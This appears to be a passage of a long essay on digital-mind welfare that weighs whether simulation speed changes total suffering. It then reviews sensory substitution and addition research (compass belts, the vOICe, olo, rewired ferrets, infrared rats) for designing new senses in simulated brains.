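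Speeding up a simulation multiplies pleasure and pain equally, so it doesn't change whether a life is good on balance. Measuring pleasure and pain by how long they feel could change the balance, because time tends to seem slower during pain than during pleasure. Vacchablogga points out that this would support pessimism about life. Mogensen notes that the difference in felt duration could also explain why some philosophers think a pain outweighs a pleasure of the same intensity and clock length.

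### Whether Simone's lives are equally good

Mogensen thinks many people's confidence in the subjective measure comes from cases like Simone's, in which engineers simulate her recorded life at different speeds. If she lived for 80 years, a run that finishes in an hour has a $k$ of about 700,000. Every run feels the same from the inside, so it seems natural to say that her pleasures and pains add up to the same total each time. The runs take very different amounts of wall-clock time, so the best explanation of the equal totals would be that they depend on subjective time rather than wall-clock time.

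Mogensen accepts that this explanation would be plausible if the totals were equal, but he doesn't think we have good reason to believe they are. Some people argue that they are equal because Simone could never tell the runs apart. Mogensen asks what her inability to tell them apart means for experiences that last for some time.

Mogensen counts two experiences as subjectively indistinguishable if, at every moment of either one, the subject's experience gives her no way to know anything that is true of that moment but false of the corresponding moment in the other. Being unable to tell them apart afterwards is not enough. Someone who has been in pain for one minute, with false memories of five earlier minutes of pain, can't tell this from six minutes of real pain. But she has suffered less, and she could have told the difference during the five minutes when nothing hurt.

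This definition requires a rule for which moments of the two runs to compare. If we compare them at the same wall-clock time, then after ten minutes Simone is 13 years old in the one-hour run and a newborn in the run at $k$ = 1, and she could easily tell these apart. If we compare the same stages of her life, she can't tell the runs apart, but we have already assumed that subjective time is the right way to line them up.

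A defender might define two experiences as indistinguishable if some pairing of their moments makes them so. Mogensen's counterexample is two minds in constant pain, one for one second and the other for two. The rule $f(t) = 2t$ pairs their moments so that neither mind could tell them apart. Under this definition the pains are indistinguishable, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

The example shows that indistinguishability, defined this way, doesn't guarantee equal value. It is less clear that the example shows anything about Simone. If both pains occur at $k$ = 1, they differ in their number of steps, while Simone's runs don't, so someone could agree that the two-second pain is worse and still think her lives are equally good. If the two-second pain is instead the one-second computation run at half speed, the example is Simone's case on a smaller scale, and a defender of subjective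 time will deny that the two-second pain is worse.

Vacchablogga's principle can still hold if what a pain is like includes its whole length. The two-second pain at $k$ = 1 is then unlike the one-second pain, even though no moment of it is different. But we would still need to know what makes a pain longer in the relevant sense, so the principle alone doesn't determine which clock to use.

### How much pain could fill the gaps

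Mogensen also argues that felt duration seems unimportant once we have a theory of what it is. Suppose an event feels longer when people have more thoughts during it. Two patients have the same toothache for ten minutes, but one thinks twice as fast, so hers feels longer. Her thoughts might make the pain more intense if she dwells on it or expects it to get worse. But if the pain stays equally intense, he sees no reason to think that her faster thinking makes it worse.

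*The Subject in Subjective Time* replies to this argument. When people imagine thinking faster, they picture a racing mind, which is a familiar and fairly trivial experience. But speeding up the whole mind would make the world seem to slow down, because the processes behind perception would be faster too. This reply is reasonable, and it applies here because raising $k$ speeds up every process in the brain together.

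If perception is discrete, as some theories hold, a pain might be worse because it contains more perceptual frames. Mogensen objects that a mind's experience could be continuous, with no separate frames to count. If we treated an unbroken stretch of consciousness as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second of it, which is absurd.

Finer temporal resolution could also make pain worse by letting the brain feel brief peaks in intensity. Suppose pain switches rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. A brain that feels each change suffers a badness of 4 half the time and 64 the other half, for an average of 34. A brain that blurs the changes into a constant intensity of 5 suffers a badness of only 25. Mogensen considers this effect possible, but it depends on badness rising faster than intensity and on the blurred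 pain being no more intense than the average. The effect doesn't apply to steady pain, and it wouldn't make a uniformly faster simulation worse, because the brain's temporal resolution stays the same in simulated time.

He thinks there is one other way in which the number of frames might matter. Suppose conscious experience comes in short bursts, or percepts, separated by gaps of unconsciousness that nobody notices. If a percept lasts $x$ milliseconds and a gap lasts $y$, a person who seems to be in continuous pain is really in pain for only this fraction of the time:

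$$\frac{x}{x+y}$$

If percepts come more often but each still lasts $x$, the gaps shrink and more of the time contains pain. The fraction can't rise above 1, so the total can increase by at most a factor of

$$\frac{1}{x/(x+y)} = 1 + \frac{y}{x}$$

Nobody knows the values of $x$ and $y$, or whether there are gaps at all. If percepts and gaps both last 50 ms, an hour of apparent pain contains 30 minutes of real pain, and filling the gaps at most doubles it. If percepts last 10 ms and gaps last 90 ms, the hour contains six minutes of real pain, and filling the gaps can multiply it by ten. Filling the gaps could multiply the pain by 1,000 only if the gaps were 999 times as long as the percepts. Someone who seemed to be in pain for a whole 16-hour day would then be in pain for less than a minute.

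Mogensen uses this limit to question claims that digital minds running millions of times faster could suffer millions of times more per hour. The limit depends on three assumptions: pain keeps the same intensity, its badness depends on how much clock time it fills, and percepts become more frequent while staying about the same length. He knows of no reason to believe the last assumption.

A uniform speed-up breaks the assumption about length because it shortens percepts as well as the gaps between them. At $k$ = 1,000, a 50 ms percept and a 50 ms gap each shrink to 0.05 ms of wall-clock time. Pain still fills half of every wall-clock hour, so the multiplier is 1, not 2. If the amount of clock time filled with pain is what matters, raising $k$ doesn't increase the simulated brain's suffering per wall-clock hour.

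Michael St. Jules, whom *The Subject in Subjective Time* cites, has pointed out that the limit would not apply if percepts took no time at all. We would then have to count percepts instead of adding up their lengths, and twice as many would mean twice as much pain. The thesis regards instantaneous percepts as unlikely, and they seem especially unlikely in a simulated brain, where recognising something as painful takes many steps.

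### Replies based on the physical process

Mogensen rejects the argument that Simone's lives must be equally good because they involve the same computation, on the grounds that abstract models of computation leave out time. But a defender of subjective time can argue without appealing to computation. Suppose two brains go through the same physical events, except that in one, signals travel twice as fast and neurons fire at intervals half as long. The faster brain goes through the same pain in half the time, and many people would find it strange to say that it has suffered only half as much.

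This reply avoids any dispute over Turing machines, but it depends on the premise that the speed of a physical process doesn't affect how much experience it produces. Someone who measures pain by wall-clock time will deny this and say that the slower brain was in pain for longer. Comparing the two brains makes the subjective measure seem natural but gives no independent reason to accept it. But Mogensen's objection to the argument from computation doesn't show that the slower brain suffers more.

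The wall-clock measure also has strange results. On this measure, running a contented simulated brain at $k$ = 1/1,000 would multiply its pleasure per simulated hour by 1,000 without any extra computing. Slowing down a brain in pain by the same factor would make its suffering 1,000 times worse, though the brain could never notice or report the difference.

These results are harder to accept given that lowering a processor's clock rate lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals that cross its circuits. Suppose the circuits need 0.3 nanoseconds to settle after each tick of the clock. They then wait 0.2 nanoseconds for the next tick at two billion ticks per second, and 4.7 nanoseconds at 200 million. A pain that takes ten billion ticks would last five seconds at the faster setting and 50 seconds at the slower one, but the circuits would be active for three seconds in both cases.

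If the simulated brain feels nothing during the waits, the waits shouldn't add to its pain any more than dreamless sleep would. Even someone who measures pain by clock time should then agree that both runs contain the same amount. Mogensen acknowledges in a note that people who believe in unnoticed gaps in experience might reject the assumption that Simone's experiences take up different amounts of clock time.

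Anyone who rejects this reply would have to say that the pain continues while the circuits wait, perhaps because they hold their states until the next tick. But then a thousand-year pause halfway through a headache, like the one halfway through the chord, would add a thousand years of pain, which is hard to believe. Still, the reply can't show that a run on a new chip with faster-settling circuits contains as much pain as a run on the old one, because the new chip would shorten the active time as well.

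### Counting welfare per subject

*The Subject in Subjective Time* proposes a different way of adding up welfare. On what it calls the container view, subjects matter as places where pleasure and pain occur, and the natural way to find the total is to add up the amount present at each moment of clock time. On the subject view, pleasure and pain matter because they happen to someone, so we should ask how much of the subject's mental life they occupy. If $E(t)$ is the level of welfare at clock time $t$, and $T(t)$ measures how far the subject's mental processing has advanced, the two totals are

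$$\int E(t)\,dt \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int E(t)\,T'(t)\,dt$$

For a simulated brain at a steady speed, $T'(t)$ equals $k$. At $k$ = 1,000, an hour of pain at a level of −5 therefore comes to −5 on the container view and −5,000 on the subject view. Both calculations use the same intensity of pain at each moment.

The subject view assumes that the subject's extent depends on mental processing. According to the thesis, Mogensen replied that we might be our feelings rather than our thoughts. If so, the speed of thought has no obvious bearing on how much of the subject there is.

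The thesis argues in response that we don't normally measure brain activity by how long it takes. A response that involves a million neuron firings still involves a million when the brain runs at half speed, though they take twice as long. We could add up the activity present at each instant and get a larger total for the slower brain, but nobody would call that the amount of firing. Perhaps we should measure feelings in the same way. This is a fair challenge to the wall-clock measure, but it doesn't prove that feelings resemble firings in this respect, and the thesis doesn't present the case as complete.

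Anyone who measures experience by the amount of processing also has to choose a unit. Tomasik suggests that if a happiness algorithm takes 20 steps, running those steps matters equally at any speed. Counting steps works for comparing two runs of the same program, but not in general, because halving the integration step $\Delta t$ doubles the number of steps in a simulated headache without making it any worse. Simulated time has a similar problem, because rescaling every quantity that involves time changes the number of simulated seconds without changing the calculation.

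A better unit would be one that these changes don't affect, such as the number of neuron firings, or simulated time divided by the brain's own time constants. All of Simone's runs are equal by either measure. Neither gives us a way to compare her with a simulated fly, whose neurons differ in number and organisation. Mogensen raises a similar problem about comparing amounts of thought, which he likens to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. There may be a definite answer to whether a faster Simone suffers more, even if there is none to whether an hour of her pain equals an hour of a fly's.

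## Sending new signals through existing senses

Designers could also leave a simulated brain's speed and circuits unchanged and rewrite only the encoder. Touch neurons could then respond to a compass, or hearing neurons to a camera. Engineers have done something very similar with living people by turning the new information into ordinary vibrations or sounds, so the human evidence is more direct here than for changes of speed. In *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, Eagleman and Perrotta (2023) call the technique sensory substitution when it replaces a lost sense, and sensory addition when it supplies something that no human sense provides, such as the direction of magnetic north.

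### A compass felt around the waist

The feelSpace belt, which researchers in Osnabrück developed, gives its wearer a compass through touch. An electronic compass in the belt measures the wearer's heading, $h$, in degrees clockwise from magnetic north. In the version that *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* describes, sixteen small motors sit at equal distances around the waist, each covering 22.5°, and only the one nearest north vibrates. If we number the motors clockwise from 0 at the navel, the active motor is

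$$n = \text{round}\left(\frac{360 - h}{22.5}\right) \bmod 16$$

Someone facing north feels motor 0 vibrate at the navel. If they turn west, $h$ is 270 and motor 4 vibrates on their right side.

The vibration excites touch receptors in the skin under the motor. Their nerve fibres carry spikes to the spinal cord and on to the part of the brain that handles touch at the waist. The same fibres would respond to a phone buzzing in a waistband, and the spikes don't indicate that the signal has a magnetic source. In a simulated brain, the encoder could excite the simulated fibres directly, without motors.

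The compass signal differs from other touches in how it changes when the wearer moves. If they turn 90° to the right, the vibration moves a quarter of the way around the waist to the left, but it stays in place as they walk straight ahead. A rule that links a movement to the resulting change in sensory input is called a sensorimotor contingency. The wearer has to learn this rule well enough to use it without working it out each time, and then connect it with places, for example by learning that home lies in the direction of the buzz.

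### Pictures turned into touch and sound

The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built the first well-known device of this kind in the 1960s. It converted a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrating pins against the user's back, and blind people learned to recognise and locate objects with it. A later version, the Tongue Display Unit, delivers the pattern to the tongue.

Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, review fifty years of results from such devices. Within an hour or two, most users of the touch devices can walk around and avoid obstacles. Users need about eight hours of training to reach a reasonable standard with the Tongue Display Unit. Users can also judge that an object is approaching because its pattern on the skin grows, although that pattern is flat.

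Other devices turn pictures into sound. The best known, the vOICe, scans each picture from left to right, using higher pitch for higher positions and greater loudness for brighter points. A white line that slopes upwards to the right becomes a tone that rises in pitch. Trained users can point at objects and sort them into categories. Deroy and Auvray find it striking that people learn the vOICe fairly quickly, given that its code is largely arbitrary. Users have to learn which sound represents a square, whereas a square presented on the skin keeps its shape.

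None of these devices comes close to ordinary sight. Users are slower and less accurate than sighted people, and nobody has shown that they can follow several objects at once. The skin also transmits much less spatial detail than the eye, so touch may never be good enough for driving a car.

There is much less evidence about what users experience than about what they can do. The most quoted report comes from Gerard Guarniero, a blind user of the touch device. He wrote in 1974 that the sensations soon stopped feeling as if they were on his back, and that objects came to have a top, a bottom and two sides, but no depth. Guarniero was a philosophy student, and Deroy and Auvray think his report needs experimental support.

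In a 2007 study by Auvray's team, many of the blindfolded sighted participants said that using the vOICe was more like seeing when they located an object and more like hearing when they identified one. Some compared it to an unfamiliar sense, such as sonar. Two people who had lost their sight later in life reported visual images when using the vOICe, but they might have been remembering the colours and textures of familiar things.

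Brain scans can't settle what the experience is like either. Training with these devices increases activity in the visual cortex, which some researchers take as a sign that users see, but activity there can produce an experience of touch. Ron Kupers and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of people who had trained with the Tongue Display Unit. Three of eight people blind from early life, and one of five who went blind later, felt something on the tongue. None of the blind participants had reported such feelings before training.

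### Living with the compass belt

According to Nautilus, Udo Wächter wore the belt for six weeks in the pilot study and could then point towards home from a town 100 miles away. This is only one person's story, with no measure of how well he could have done it before. The first published belt study, *Beyond sensory substitution* by Nagel, Carl and colleagues, had four participants.

König, Schumann and colleagues (2016) ran a larger trial, reported in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*. For seven weeks, nine people wore the belt whenever they were awake, and five controls did not wear one. Both groups spent about an hour and a half each day on outdoor activities that involved finding their way.

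The researchers tested whether the belt improved performance by having participants walk winding routes of about 20 metres and then return directly to the start, all while remembering numbers. The belt seemed to make both groups worse before training and to help the wearers afterwards, but none of these effects was statistically significant. With only 14 people, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. König and colleagues also point out that the routes were short enough for people to rely on the balance organs in their inner ears.

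Other tests have been more favourable. The 2005 study found an improvement on simpler routes. *Sensory Augmentation for the Blind* reports that one person who had lost their sight later in life performed better after long training with the belt. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, the researchers reset the belt to point to a "north" they had chosen in virtual reality. A simulated brain in a virtual world would be in a similar situation, since designers can choose what any signal tracks. These results suggest that the belt can improve navigation, but the benefit depends on the task and perhaps on the person.

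The wearers in the seven-week trial reported much clearer changes in experience. Each week they rated how far they agreed with statements such as that the belt kept them aware of where home was. Their ratings for the perception of space rose by 0.11 points a week on a five-point scale, while the controls' ratings hardly changed. One wearer said that space was "getting wider and deeper" because they were aware of landmarks they couldn't see.

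Kaspar, Koenig and colleagues (2014), in *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation*, analysed interviews and questionnaires from the same participants. Eight of the nine wearers, and none of the controls, said they had developed a new spatial perception. The wearers described differences in how objects and places were arranged around them, rather than a sense of a magnetic field. For example, an object's alignment with north or south came to seem like one of its features.

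Expectation could explain some of these reports. The researchers asked both groups to pay attention to their perception of space, but only the wearers had a special device that might lead them to expect a change. A better comparison would have given the controls belts that vibrated without tracking north.

Brain scans showed that the belt's vibration affected a touch area called the secondary somatosensory cortex before the seven weeks but not afterward. König and colleagues suggest that training changed how the brain processed the signal. But this comparison pooled wearers and controls, so the change could also have come from everyone becoming more familiar with the scanner task.

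### What makes one sense different from another

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001) that seeing is a way of acting. When a sighted person steps towards a chair, its image grows, and when they close their eyes, it vanishes. Closing their eyes doesn't change the sound of the chair creaking, but turning their head changes how loud the creak is in each ear. O'Regan and Noë think that these rules linking movement to sensation, and the perceiver's practical mastery of them, explain why seeing feels different from hearing. In *Summary of the Book*, O'Regan applies the same idea to colours. On his view, the laws linking our movements to changes in the light that reaches our eyes completely determine the quality of red.

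If O'Regan and Noë's theory is right, it doesn't matter which neurons carry the signal. A camera picture sent to the skin should come to feel visual as the user masters the visual rules, and a compass signal with rules of its own should come to have a new quality. The theory is attractive to designers of simulated brains, who could then create a new sense with the encoder alone.

The theory could still be right even though the belt wearers did not sense magnetism. People who see a chair are aware of the chair, not of the light striking their eyes. Similarly, someone who perceived through the belt might be aware of directions and places rather than a magnetic field. The wearers' reports fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the wearers had become good at interpreting a vibration.

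Deroy and Auvray think that using a substitution device is more like reading than seeing. A child learning to read already understands speech and learns a code that connects marks on a page with spoken words. With practice, the words come to mind automatically. Reading gives the child a second way to get meanings they could already get by listening, but it doesn't turn the marks into sounds. Similarly, a vOICe user already knows what a right angle is and learns which sound stands for it.

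Deroy and Auvray's explanation fits several findings that are hard to explain if users gain a new way of seeing. Users generally need training, often including explicit lessons in the code. They also recognise new objects faster when the objects are from categories they trained on, which suggests that they rely partly on existing knowledge. Deroy and Auvray conclude that the devices' limits are intrinsic, so better cameras and more pins wouldn't turn their use into ordinary perception.

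They acknowledge that the analogy works best for devices with an arbitrary code, such as the vOICe. It is weaker for shapes on the skin, because people already perceive shape through both touch and vision. The belt differs from both because people have no magnetic sense for it to replace, although they can already understand directions with a map or an ordinary compass.

The philosopher Ned Block holds that someone who uses Bach-y-Rita's device is still feeling touch, however skilfully they use it to learn about distant things. In *Conscious sensation, conscious perception and sensorimotor theories of consciousness*, Gamez (2014) suggests a compromise in which the differences between colour, sound and smell might come from how each sense processes and structures information, while mastery of sensorimotor contingencies might organise those sensations into a three-dimensional world. He points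 out that people can have sensations without acting. His proposal fits the belt reports rather well, since the wearers described a change in the layout of their surroundings but no sensation like a new colour or smell.

In *Can perception be extended to a "feel of north"?*, Witzel, Lübbert, O'Regan and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to tell, without asking people what they feel, whether a new signal has become perception. They reasoned that perception is automatic, since nobody has to work out which direction a loud noise came from. If people still have to interpret the signal deliberately, it hasn't become perception. Interpreting it automatically wouldn't prove that it had, because reading is automatic too.

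Their device, the NaviEar, plays a bubbling sound that varies with the direction of the wearer's head, as if a wind were blowing from the north. The wearer hears it at full volume in both ears when facing north, only in the left ear when facing east, and not at all when facing south. Ten people, including Witzel, trained with it for four to six days.

Participants became faster at matching the NaviEar's sounds to directions, but there was little sign that they did so automatically. Their accuracy at telling whether the researchers had distorted the signal rose from 55% before training to 62% after it, where guessing would give 50%. The device helped them walk straight while blindfolded, but training didn't increase the benefit. The strongest evidence came from a test in which the researchers gave them false signals and told them to ignore the sound. The false signals didn't pull them off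 course, though they should have if the NaviEar had given participants a real sense of north.

Half the participants nevertheless reported aftereffects. Some felt they could still hear the bubbles after taking the device off, and others said that for some minutes they simply knew where north was. People who show little automatic response can therefore still report changed experience.

Five days may have been too short, since the belt wearers' ratings were still rising after seven weeks. In 2017 Schumann and O'Regan found that, after training, a sound signal could automatically distort people's sense of how far they had turned in a rotating chair. The sensorimotor theory is still possible, but so far there is much better evidence that people gain a skill than that they gain a new kind of sensation.

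### A colour that no ordinary light produces

The belt and the vOICe use vibrations and sounds that could occur in everyday life. An encoder could also produce patterns of sensory activity that ordinary stimuli never produce. For example, the eye's L, M and S cones respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths, but their ranges overlap. Any light that excites the M cones also excites some of the others, so the brain normally never receives a signal from M cones alone.

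Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce that signal. They mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of each participant's retina and identified each cone's type. An instrument then tracked the eye's movements while a laser delivered 100,000 tiny pulses per second to the chosen cones. The participants saw a small coloured square slightly to one side of where they were looking.

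If $L$, $M$ and $S$ are the activity levels of the three cone types, we can describe a colour, apart from its brightness, by their shares of the total:

$$(l, m, s) = \frac{(L, M, S)}{L + M + S}$$

Activity in M cones alone gives (0, 1, 0), a colour that Fong and colleagues named "olo". They only partly achieved it. They estimate that about a third of the light absorbed by cones went to the target cone and the rest leaked into its neighbours.

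Five people took part, making 222 colour matches in all. When they saw olo, they tried to match it with laser light of nearly a single wavelength, which gives the most saturated colours in normal vision. None of them could do so until they had added white light to olo to make it paler. At that point

$$\text{olo} + \text{white} = \text{pure teal}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{olo} = \text{pure teal} - \text{white}$$

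The colour olo lies outside the range that ordinary light can produce. Participants rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the closest laser colours. They called it "teal", "green" or "green, a little blue".

Three of the five participants were co-authors, who knew the purpose of the study but not which condition they were seeing. In the control condition, the researchers aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, and the colour reverted towards that of the laser, which makes bias a less likely explanation. In another test, participants had to say which way a red line was oriented on an olo background. They did this reliably when the pulses were on target but could only guess when they weren't.

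Discover Magazine reported that outside researchers wanted more study before accepting that olo is a new colour. The NZ Herald reported that some scientists argued olo was only a more saturated green with limited practical value. Fox 5 DC's *What is 'olo'?* mentioned the objection that olo isn't new in the way red, blue or green would be, and that existing theories can explain it.

The two sides disagree less than you would think from the headlines. The matches are good evidence that participants saw a more saturated blue-green than any light could have shown them, but not that they saw a new hue. Ren Ng, who co-authored the study, told Science Friday that olo is "very nameable". Olo differs from teal roughly as a very intense red differs from pink.

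*Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* suggests that the brain uses the balance between cone types to infer the most likely stimulus, which could explain why olo looked familiar. No light excites only M cones, but some blue-green lights come closer than others, so it makes sense that olo looked like an extreme blue-green. The participants could see it without weeks of training because their visual systems already turned the balance between cones into colour.

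The participants saw olo immediately, before they could learn any laws about it, which may look like a problem for O'Regan. He could reply that olo follows the laws for teal, but to a greater degree. The instrument also preserved the normal effects of eye movement, switching cones on and off as they crossed the edge of the square. But a theory that explains colour by the balance of activity in the visual system doesn't need this extra explanation.

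Fong and colleagues suggest stimulating some of a person's cones as if they contained a fourth kind of light-sensitive pigment. This might show whether an adult brain can learn to see hues it has never seen. They haven't yet reported such an experiment.

### Writing the encoder for a simulated brain

An encoder could produce the olo pattern exactly by raising the activity of the simulated M cones and leaving the others at zero. If functionalism is true and the simulation copies a human visual system closely enough, the simulated brain should see a blue-green even more saturated than the one the five participants saw. But in people, a pattern that stays fixed on the same cones fades from view within ten seconds. It would also fade in a faithful simulation, so the encoder would have to imitate the eye's small movements rather than hold the M cones at a steady level.

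If the encoder sent camera frames to taste neurons, the human evidence suggests that the simulated brain would at first experience rapidly changing tastes. With training, it might use them to find a door or recognise a cup. Taste lacks the skin's spatial layout, which can preserve the layout of a picture, but the vOICe shows that people can learn a code without such a layout. O'Regan disagrees with Deroy and Auvray about whether the tastes would ever come to seem visual.

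All these predictions assume that the simulated brain can learn. The belt wearers had weeks of practice and brains whose connections could change. The connections in current fly simulations change little or not at all, so even if the simulated flies could feel a compass signal sent to their touch neurons, it would remain a touch that they didn't connect with direction.

In other respects, a simulated brain might do better than people do. The NaviEar took 80 to 120 ms to change its sound after the user's head turned, and Witzel and colleagues suspect that delays in touch devices make it harder for the brain to combine the new signal with its other senses. An encoder could remove the delay and control every touch fibre separately. If poor hardware is the reason substitution has not become perception, the simulated brain might get further than any human user has. If Deroy and Auvray are right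 that the obstacle lies in learning a second code, the simulated brain would become faster and more accurate at using the signal, but the process would still be more like reading than perceiving.

Olo is also a poor guide to more extreme patterns, because it lies just beyond a familiar range of colours and the brain has a close match for it. If the encoder made thousands of touch neurons fire in a random order that no object could cause, the brain might have no likely stimulus to infer. The result could be a vague buzz, something unpleasant or no stable perception at all, and the human experiments give little reason to expect one of these over the others.

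The human participants had also used their senses normally for years before they tried a new signal. An emulation of an adult would inherit that experience, but a simulated brain that had received camera pictures only as sound from the beginning would not. According to Deroy and Auvray's account, such a brain would lack the earlier way of perceiving objects that a substitution code builds on, unless touch or another sense supplied one. According to O'Regan and Noë's account, it could learn the rules of vision directly and come to see.

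## Adding circuits for a new sense

An encoder can only send signals through sensory neurons that a simulated brain already has. Designers could instead add receptors, pathways and processing circuits built for infrared light, say, or for a bat's sonar. Biologists have added parts of this kind to living animals. The animals' behaviour shows what they learned to tell apart, but it is much harder to find out whether they gained a new kind of experience. (Every prediction below about a simulated brain's experience assumes that it has some.)

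Pit vipers sense infrared with a separate organ that forms a thermal image of their prey. Giving a simulated brain this sense would mean adding a copy of that organ and the circuits behind it. For people, according to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, the leading idea is to put particles in the eye that turn infrared into visible light, which researchers have tried in mice. The eye's own photoreceptors then detect that light, so the person would presumably see infrared as ordinary light. The equivalent in a simulated brain would be to change the encoder rather than add circuits.

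### What designers would have to specify

Designers who want to give a simulated rat brain an infrared sense need a receptor model, a rule that turns the intensity of the light into neural activity. Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013), in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, used such a rule in living rats. Their detector triggered electrical pulses in the brain at a rate that rose steeply with intensity, to a maximum of 400 per second. Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, later chose a rule under which each available pulse rate occurred equally often. This gave the rats more information, because no rate was reserved for intensities they rarely encountered.

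A receptor is useless until it connects to a circuit. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* describes a device that turns infrared into blue light beside neurons that respond to blue. The infrared made the neurons produce a current, but the test did not examine any effects beyond that.

The brain also needs a map that preserves where each signal came from. In the sequel, the rats wore four detectors around their heads, and each detector drove a different place in the brain. The team summarised the whole signal as

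$$\mathbf{s}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} f_i(t)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $f_i$ is the pulse rate at place $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ points in the direction of detector $i$. If the two front detectors point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and each produces 300 pulses per second while the rear ones produce none, the sum is (0, 600), or straight ahead. The rat's brain doesn't have to calculate this sum, but it does rely on the layout. Neuronline's *Augmenting the Senses* describes a 2016 experiment in which researchers swapped the left and right detectors on trained rats. When a light came on to their right, the rats turned left. They learned the new layout within a day or two.

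Rats can adjust like this because their connections change with experience, so designers also need a learning rule. A simple one is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,R\,x_i\,y_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from infrared neuron $i$ to movement neuron $j$, $x_i$ and $y_j$ are their activity levels, $R$ is the reward that follows, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. If neurons for infrared on the left fire, the brain turns its body left and the body finds water, then the connections from those neurons to the neurons that turned the body grow stronger. Without a reward, $R$ is zero and the connections don't change.

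Finally, designers have to decide which existing parts of the brain the new circuit connects to. Without a link to memory, the simulated rat couldn't recognise a warm nest it had visited before. If the infrared circuit weren't connected to the circuits for fear, the rat might know exactly where a warm predator was and not be afraid. Functionalists would say that all these choices together determine what sensing infrared would be like, at least if the rest of the brain stays the same. But nobody has a method for working out the experience from the choices.

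### Whether a brain area keeps its old character

The closest thing to a method is to look at what happens when part of the brain starts receiving signals from an unusual source. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë distinguish two outcomes. In cortical dominance, an area of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) keeps producing the same kind of experience as before. In cortical deference, the experience changes to match the new source.

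Some amputees provide an example of dominance. When someone touches their face, they feel it on both the face and the missing arm. The brain area that used to receive signals from the arm now seems to receive them from the face, but it still produces a feeling in the arm.

Hurley and Noë's main human example of deference is Braille reading by people who have been blind from early life. Their visual cortex is active as they read. Magnetic pulses applied to it make them misread, and they report missing or extra dots. In sighted people, such pulses disturb vision but not touch. So the blind readers' visual cortex seems to produce experiences of touch.

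Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, are more sceptical. They note that pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand did, which is odd if the visual cortex was only helping with touch. Pulses over the visual cortex also impair blind people's processing of words, so the mistakes might come from a problem with language. This is a good reason to doubt that the visual cortex has taken on a new function, but it is a less convincing explanation of the extra dots. Some blind users of the Tongue Display Unit also felt sensations on the tongue when pulses were applied over the visual cortex.

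Hurley and Noë look for the explanation of deference in how the brain activity fits into the continuing exchange between brain, body and surroundings, which extends the sensorimotor theory that Noë developed with O'Regan. Signals crossing from one sense to another may not be enough to produce deference. Some people see colours when they hear words, and brain scans show activity in a colour area of their visual cortex. If the words reach that area by an unusual route, the signals have crossed between senses but the area has kept its old character. Young brains may defer where mature ones don't, but Hurley and Noë doubt that age is the whole explanation.

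### Ferrets with eyes connected to auditory cortex

The most famous evidence for deference comes from newborn ferrets that the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rewired. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how the surgeon damages one of the places where fibres from the eye normally end, then cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye grow into the auditory thalamus, and it passes their signals on to the auditory cortex instead.

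The auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map that runs from low to high frequencies. In rewired ferrets, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found a two-dimensional map of the retina there instead (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*). Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found groups of neurons that preferred lines at a particular angle, as neurons in visual cortex do (*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*). Pallas, Littman and Moore reported that the links between the two halves of the brain had changed too (*Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, 1999). According to Hurley and Noë, however, the area kept its connections with other auditory areas and formed none with the visual cortex.

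Sur's team then tested whether light in the rewired cortex seemed like light or like sound to ferrets. *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (Mind Hacks, 2006) explains the method. The researchers rewired only one half of each ferret's brain. Using the normal half, they taught the ferrets to go one way when they saw a light and the other way when they heard a sound. They then showed them a light in a part of the visual field that only the rewired half received. The ferrets went the way they had learned to go for light.

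Later surgery confirmed that the ferrets' responses to light depended on the rewired cortex. Destroying it greatly reduced these responses, but not responses to sound. Destroying what remained of the normal visual pathway on that side made little difference.

The ferret experiment doesn't establish that animals experience visual signals as visual wherever the brain first processes them, though Mind Hacks draws that conclusion. A ferret only had to sort the new signal with lights instead of sounds, and it could have done so using any feature the signal shared with normal vision, such as how it shifted when the eyes moved. Hurley and Noë count the ferrets as a case of deference, but they report that Ned Block doubted the experience had changed along with the function.

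Makin and Krakauer doubt that even the function changed very much, because the ferrets only had to detect a light, which a sensory area could do without becoming visual cortex. This slightly understates the result, since the ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though not as well as with normal vision. But auditory and visual cortex have similar basic wiring, and some visual inputs reach the auditory cortex even in ordinary ferrets (*Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex*). Makin and Krakauer leave open whether signals from the eye would have worked as well in the prefrontal cortex, which is organised differently. A new sense added to a simulated brain therefore may not work in just any area with spare neurons.

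### Infrared light in the brains of adult rats

The infrared rats were adults and kept all their existing senses. In the 2013 experiment, six rats first learned to poke their noses into whichever of three ports was lit. The team then fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and connected it to the part of the touch cortex that serves the whiskers. The ports now lit up in infrared, which rats can't see.

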